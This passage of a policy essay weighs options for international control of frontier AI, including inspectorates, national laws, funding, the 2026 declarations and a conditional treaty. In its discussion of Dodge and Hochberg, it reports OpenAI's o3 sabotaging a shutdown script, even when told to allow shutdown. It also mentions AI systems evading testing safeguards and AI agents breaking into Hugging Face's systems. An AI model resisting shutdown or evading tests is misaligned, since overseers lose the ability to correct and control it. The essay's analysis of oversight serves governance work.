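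The WHO can still do useful safety work with governments' consent. Its teams have long inspected the two laboratories, one American and one Russian, that hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Governments could extend these visits to other laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens, but the WHO would need reliable funding, more biosafety experts and its members' agreement to let the teams in. It would also need faster access to the site of an outbreak whose origin is unclear.

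The biological convention would need much more, starting with a new protocol. Its members would have to agree to make their yearly declarations compulsory, create a professional inspectorate and give someone other than the Security Council the power to order a visit. The Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, but not to inspect a laboratory where someone may be developing them. An investigation that began after someone had used an engineered pathogen would be too late to prevent the harm.

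The WHO mainly deals with disease, wherever it comes from, and the convention deals with deliberate weapons, so neither is clearly responsible for laboratory accidents. No international body can demand to check whether a civilian laboratory doing risky but lawful research has working air filters. This is arguably the largest gap. A separate treaty on high-risk laboratories might be easier to agree than a new weapons protocol, because nobody would have to accuse a government of bad intentions.

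### Changes to national law

A treaty that creates a global body does very little until each member changes its own law, and the first obstacle is getting the treaty approved. In China, the standing committee of the national legislature approves important treaties. In Britain, the government can ratify a treaty unless Parliament objects within 21 sitting days. An American president who cannot get 67 senators to support a treaty can sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president can usually abandon it, as happened with the 2015 Iran deal. Other governments would be foolish to rely on such an agreement when deciding whether to dismantle their data centres.

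Inspectors need a legal right to enter private buildings. The American law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty shows how national legislation can delay and weaken inspections. Congress passed it in 1998, a year after the treaty took effect, and international inspectors did not reach American industrial plants until 2000. The law sensibly provides for a search warrant if the owner refuses entry, but it also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad. The treaty allows no such refusal, and if every country gave itself the same exceptions, challenge inspections would achieve very little.

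An AI treaty should therefore set out the minimum content of the national laws and require members to pass them before it takes effect. Each country would need at least:

- a definition of the training runs and data centres that require a licence, linked to the treaty's threshold so that it changes automatically;
- a regulator that can pause a run at once and explain itself to a court afterwards;
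- a right of entry for international inspectors, with a warrant available within hours;
- penalties large enough to matter to a company worth a trillion dollars.

A company should not be able to keep inspectors out by calling everything a trade secret, but it needs some remedy if they leak its methods. International officials usually have immunity from national courts, so the company may be unable to sue them. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows officials to be disciplined for breaching confidentiality, lets the organisation's head waive their immunity, and provides a commission to settle disputes. An AI body would need all of these and probably a compensation fund, because a stolen training method could be worth billions. Large data centres also hold customers' files, such as hospital records, so the law should let inspectors see how the chips are working without letting them read those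 files.

Incident reporting is the easiest reform to start with because it requires no foreign inspections. The EU already makes developers of the most capable models report serious incidents. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. But governments still have no duty to tell one another about such incidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, which the Soviet Union at first concealed, governments took only five months to agree on a convention that requires countries to report a nuclear accident that could affect others. It came into force a month later. Governments could agree on a similar convention for AI now. If they wait for an AI accident, they may agree just as easily, but the accident may be much worse.

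### Money and staff

The UN could not pay for an inspectorate now. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, according to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres has proposed a further small cut for 2027, to about $3.3 billion, and that the UN has already eliminated 3,116 posts.

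The larger problem is that members do not pay what they have agreed to. In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August. The United States paid $725 million in September, but unpaid contributions to the regular budget still came to $1.46 billion in October. India's delegate complained that a single country owed more than 90% of that sum (The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026)). He meant the United States, whose total debt to the UN, including peacekeeping, is over $4 billion.

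An accounting rule made the shortage worse. For 75 years the UN had to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. In June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this practice for four years. Otherwise the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027. Ramanathan said the change would keep the UN running until its finances could be repaired, but would not itself repair them (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)).

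An AI inspectorate would be cheap by comparison. Suppose it had to visit 500 large data centres four times a year, and each visit took five inspectors five days, including travel and writing up. That makes 50,000 working days a year. If each inspector spent 150 days a year on visits, the body would need about 333 inspectors. With two other employees for each inspector, such as analysts, lawyers, translators and people to run the chip register, the total would be about 1,000.

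At the chemical weapons organisation's average of €140,000 per employee, a staff of 1,000 would cost €140 million a year, somewhat less than the IAEA spends on verification. The true figure would be higher, because that average is several years old and AI engineers are expensive. Even double that cost would equal only about a tenth of the UN's regular budget.

Permanent inspectors at every site would cost far more. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of the 500 data centres would require about 5,000. The body would have to rely on cameras and automatic measurements at most sites and keep resident inspectors only at the few that do the most dangerous work.

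Recruitment may be harder than funding. A skilled AI engineer can earn several times a UN salary at a leading developer, and the body would need people good enough to notice when those developers were hiding something. Its own treaty could allow it to pay more than the UN does, or it could borrow staff from national regulators for a few years at a time. Borrowing staff from the companies would be quicker, but those staff would be inspecting their former colleagues and competitors.

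The body should also have its own budget, separate from the UN's. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget. If it paid the same share of the body's budget and then stopped, the body would lose more than a fifth of its income. Members could guard against this by each paying a year's contribution into a reserve when they joined. If the body cost €280 million a year, the American deposit would be about €62 million, a very small sum for a government that wants other countries' data centres inspected.

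## What governments have accepted, and how the work could be divided without all the major powers

Between September and November 2026, politicians, AI companies and the UN Secretary-General put forward four main plans for controlling frontier AI. None of them is legally binding, and none would let an international inspector into a data centre.

| Initiative | Companies | States | The UN | A possible new body | Status |
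|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | Test models before release and let outsiders evaluate them | Coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents | Members build on existing mechanisms | Members "explore" one that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states | Political statement |
| Paris Call, November | Disclose risks and keep the means to shut models down | Protect whistleblowers and clarify who pays for damage | No task | Signatories explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents | Signed declaration without legal force |
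| Guterres's request, November | No specific task | Agree on a framework within a year | Hosts the effort | "Independent and credible oversight", with no details | Request |
| Manchester Compact, November | Be open about risks and report incidents quickly | Agree that humans must keep control of AI | No task | None, though independent experts would check developers | British aim for 2027 |

### What the signatories promised

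Reports differ on how many countries signed the September call. Stanciuc counted 21, while Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, gave 22. The official list that Finland's president published on 21 September has 22 signatures, but two are Finnish and one belongs to the president of the European Commission, so it covers 20 countries. Stanciuc used a Dutch copy released a day later. Another country may have joined by then, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice.

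The firmest demand in the call is for "mandatory" testing before release, but the signatories ask companies to put this in their own safety protocols and do not promise to pass laws requiring it. They also do not specify what states would do once the proposed institution had convened them.

Nine heads of state and government and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The Paris Call is weaker than the September call on testing, because developers agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". It is stronger on shutdowns, because developers promise to keep the means to stop any model under their control, even during training and internal use, when outsiders may not know that the model exists. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive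 results of their tests in a standard format, so people can compare them.

The companies also promise to follow safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, but the most important authorities for them are American, and the United States did not sign. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta.

Twenty-four countries have signed at least one of the two texts, but only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway have signed both. France, Japan and the United Kingdom did not sign the September call but signed the other text in Paris. The United States, China and India have signed neither.

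Guterres made his request on 23 November, at the summit that produced the Bridgetown Call. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. A year is very little time, given that creating the UN's scientific panel and appointing its members took 17 months.

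Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so he will not see the work through. A successor needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto before the General Assembly can make the appointment. The Council had not chosen anyone by 4 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In its tenth straw poll, the UN trade chief Rebeca Grynspan had the most support, with 11 members in favour and four against, but two of the four were permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and only one permanent member against. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had three permanent members against him.

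One candidate for UN Secretary-General called in September for the world to regulate AI much as it regulates nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Secretary-General who held that view could only propose an agency, and would owe the job to the five permanent members of the Security Council, the governments most able to block that agency.

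Britain's plan is the least developed of the four, but it would go through the group with the most useful membership. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposes that the G20 agree on a Manchester Compact with four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends. The G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken the guardrails further.

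Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those that cannot test models themselves.

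Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting avoids passing a law that might soon need changing. But Britain would need a law to enforce whatever the G20 agreed, and it could start drafting one now.

### The American and Chinese positions

The US government accepts some control of frontier AI at home but rejects international control. In its July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House proposed to export American AI to allies, tighten controls on chips and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It later began examining frontier models before release because of fears about cybersecurity, although the scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026).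 In September 2026, American technology executives accepted a voluntary code of conduct at a meeting with President Trump. At the UN that month, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre.

The Chinese government is much friendlier to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation on AI. The government also supports risk assessment, sharing information about threats and help for developing countries. But the plan does not limit AI training or provide for inspectors.

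On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in Shanghai. It would mainly promote cooperation, share technology and develop common governance frameworks, so it would be closer to a forum with some benefit-sharing than to an enforcement body. A year later, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) still treated the organization's creation as uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

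American opposition is the more visible obstacle to a global body, but Chinese opposition may be another large one. China has never had to say whether it would let foreigners inspect its data centres, because the United States has not offered to accept inspections.

### The case against limits

Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They think that the United States should not even try to negotiate limits. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

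1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and each government sees AI as a way to get its own.
2. China would cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, but nobody could make the Chinese government obey it.
3. Inspectors could not catch the cheating, because one model can do legal work, hacking and biology without any change that they could see.
4. China is behind, so a general slowdown would mostly cost the United States.
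5. The United States should therefore develop AI as fast as it can, and deny China and its allies chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and talent.

Their historical evidence is mixed. They point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War and that the Soviet Union violated arms control agreements. But other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act, so that case is much better evidence about punishment than about verification. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that had no inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspectors, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The United States later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, and left it in 2019.

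The claim about verification is right about how people use models, but it is much weaker for large training runs because of the chips and electricity they need. Dodge and Hochberg say that neither can be inspected or capped, yet their own policy requires officials to know where chips go and who rents them. They admit that some chips get past current controls. For example, in February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

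They could reply that a policy of denial tolerates leaks better than a treaty does. If smugglers get a fifth of the chips through, China still has fewer chips, but hiding a fifth of its chips in secret data centres could ruin a treaty. The reply is good when the limit is low. But the 10,000 H100 chips that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷, so a higher limit is much easier to verify, at least until training methods improve.

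The objection about military advantage is stronger. If both countries accept the same limit, the one behind can catch up and the leader loses its lead, which no inspection system can prevent. An American president would accept such a limit only if the lead seemed likely to disappear anyway, or if moving further ahead seemed more dangerous than losing it.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that such systems are developing, "in layman's terms", a mind of their own. Denying chips to China would not stop an American company from losing control of a model, and developing AI as quickly as possible would probably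 make that loss of control more likely.

China also might not cheat as readily as they expect. If a slowdown helps China because it is behind, China would lose that benefit once the United States caught it cheating and resumed its own training. The Chinese government might still cheat if it expected to win before anyone noticed, so the objection is a better reason to demand early and intrusive inspections than to refuse to negotiate.

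Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If those estimates are right, the longer the United States waits to negotiate, the less it will be able to offer or threaten.

### An agreement between the United States and China

The two leading countries could start without everyone else by agreeing on limits and inviting others to join later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, and other governments negotiated changes before joining. Countries without nuclear weapons obtained firmer promises of peaceful technology and of talks on disarmament. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on one narrow point about AI, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

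The two governments could set a limit on training, inspect each other's data centres and warn each other about accidents. Each would license its own companies. This would cover most of the developers able to train the most capable models, and neither country would have to accept an outside authority.

But the two powers would have no impartial judge for a disputed breach, and the main penalty would be that the other side resumed its own training. The agreement would not bind a French company or a data centre in the Gulf until their governments joined. Other countries would have no promise of a share in the benefits, and they might suspect the two powers of protecting their own lead.

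### A club that controls chips and market access

Governments could also form a club that sets common rules and restricts trade with outsiders that refuse to follow them. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues works this way, and Belfield's allied project does in part. Dodge and Hochberg would also restrict trade in chips, but they would deny chips to China whatever it did, while a club would restore access once China accepted the same rules as the members.

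*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research finding that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and include ways to enforce them. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strict controls on AI, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

The club's power depends on who joins. The 24 countries that signed the September call or the Paris Call include the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential equipment for chip factories. The United States, South Korea and Taiwan have signed neither. Without those three, the members would have to apply pressure mainly by restricting access to their customers.

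Suppose an American developer earns $40 billion a year, including $10 billion in the club's countries. If the club demands tests that cost $500 million a year, the developer will almost certainly pay for them to keep those sales. But if the club tells it to cancel a model that it expects to earn an extra $30 billion a year elsewhere, it will probably leave the club's markets. These invented figures suggest that market access is enough to obtain testing and openness but may not be enough to stop a dangerous training run.

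The club could do much more with the United States as a member, but American policy might change after each election. Chesterman gives the example of the export controls that the Biden administration adopted for some advanced models in January 2025. The next administration declined to enforce them and moved to withdraw them, though it kept controls on advanced chips.

The club could set rules, license developers, inspect its own members and punish outsiders through trade, but it could not inspect China unless China joined. Outsiders would also have little reason to trust its judgments about them.

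### A treaty that takes effect when danger appears

Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is might still agree on what to do if a danger appears. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would have to undergo audits. If the auditors found that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause.

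National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, would set the threshold and examine models during training, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check how well developers protected and managed their models. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would make no exception for an international laboratory. An international body might carry out inspections, but states would remain responsible for enforcement.

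A sceptical government gives up little by signing the conditional treaty. Suppose that pausing frontier AI would cost a country $500 billion, and its government thinks there is only a 2% chance that anyone will ever find an unacceptable risk. An immediate limit would cost the full $500 billion, while the conditional treaty has an expected cost of $10 billion, plus the cost of the audits. A much more worried government can sign the same text because it expects the pause to happen.

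The treaty's weakest point is the audit. Britain's institute has acknowledged that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, and the September call mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards. If auditors examined ten dangerous models and had an 80% chance of catching each, there would be an 89% chance that they missed at least one. Even with a 99% chance of catching each, the chance of missing at least one would be almost 10%.

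Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers should design experiments convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps ordinary people make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. Their rule is better for the most dangerous models, because a failure to find danger may only mean that the test was poor. But it would make the treaty much less conditional, since many developers could not meet that standard.

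Proposals differ just as widely on where the first threshold should be, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the lower figure in about 18 hours, so the audits would cover much ordinary research. The higher figure would exempt most developers from audits but might miss a smaller model trained by more efficient methods.

A promise to pause later may also be hard to keep. The first country to cross a danger threshold has probably just built something its rivals lack, so it has the strongest reason to dispute the audit or leave the treaty. Governments could reduce this problem by starting inspections and chip tracking when the treaty begins, so that only the pause depends on a threshold being crossed.

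| Function | US-China agreement | Chip and market club | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Each country tests its own models. | Members share tests. | Safety institutes audit models during training. |
| Setting rules | The two governments agree on them. | Members agree on them. | The treaty sets the duties, and the institutes set the threshold. |
| Licensing | National regulators | National regulators | Not required, though developers must pass audits |
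| Inspecting | Each country inspects the other. | Only inside member countries | States, perhaps with an international body |
| Judging breaches | Each country decides for itself. | Members decide, including about outsiders. | Institutes judge models, but nobody clearly judges states. |
| Punishing | Either country can end its own restraint. | Members deny outsiders chips or customers. | Each state must restrain its own developers. |
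| Emergency response | Direct warnings between the two | Alerts among members | A pause on the dangerous model |
| Sharing benefits | Not covered | Mainly for members | Suggested as an incentive, without a detailed scheme |

The three could also work together. The United States and China could accept the conditional treaty first, and a club could then press other countries to join. If either country refused, the club could still run the audits among its members and gain experience with them.

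None of these arrangements would do much about engineered pathogens, because a careless DNA supplier could be in a small country with no AI industry. Rules on DNA suppliers would need a separate treaty or Security Council order that applied to every country.

### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI, argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He adds that there has been far too little action on climate change despite fairly clear scientific agreement, and that AI is moving faster without such agreement.

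The claim probably holds in most cases, but not in all. Chesterman himself mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. Governments had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer when British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and they agreed on the protocol in September 1987. The hole was alarming, but it had not caused anything like a war. Clear evidence of a danger is sometimes enough to make governments act, especially if companies can sell a substitute for the harmful product.

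A crisis also does not guarantee a strong institution. The Baruch Plan failed within two years of Hiroshima, and the IAEA opened only in 1957, with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet in the agreement that followed, governments denied the WHO any power to order lockdowns. Major crises can leave lasting distortions, such as the veto that the victors of the Second World War gave themselves.

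The events of 2026 are a small test of the claim. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer, dozens of governments signed statements within months but created no new institution. The break-in was probably too minor to overcome the rivalry between the United States and China. Interest may also fade quickly. Chesterman notes that governments launched several AI safety institutes around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, but two years later the summit had dropped "safety" from its title and many attendees compared it to a trade show.

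He also sees some value in non-binding agreements, because human rights law began with broad commitments that required little of governments. But the two main treaties based on the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights came into force only in 1976, 28 years later. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use, a limit on AI training would be badly out of date after three years.

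Governments can make better use of a crisis if they prepare for it. After Chernobyl, they agreed quickly on reporting nuclear accidents, partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines the year before. Scholefield and colleagues recommend incident reporting because people may support strong measures only after they have seen concrete harm. Diplomats could draft an inspection agreement and settle how to measure computing power before an AI accident makes both tasks urgent.

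This approach only works if the first crisis is small enough to recover from. An engineered pandemic might kill hundreds of millions of people before governments could meet and sign an agreement, so rules for DNA suppliers should be in place before one happens.
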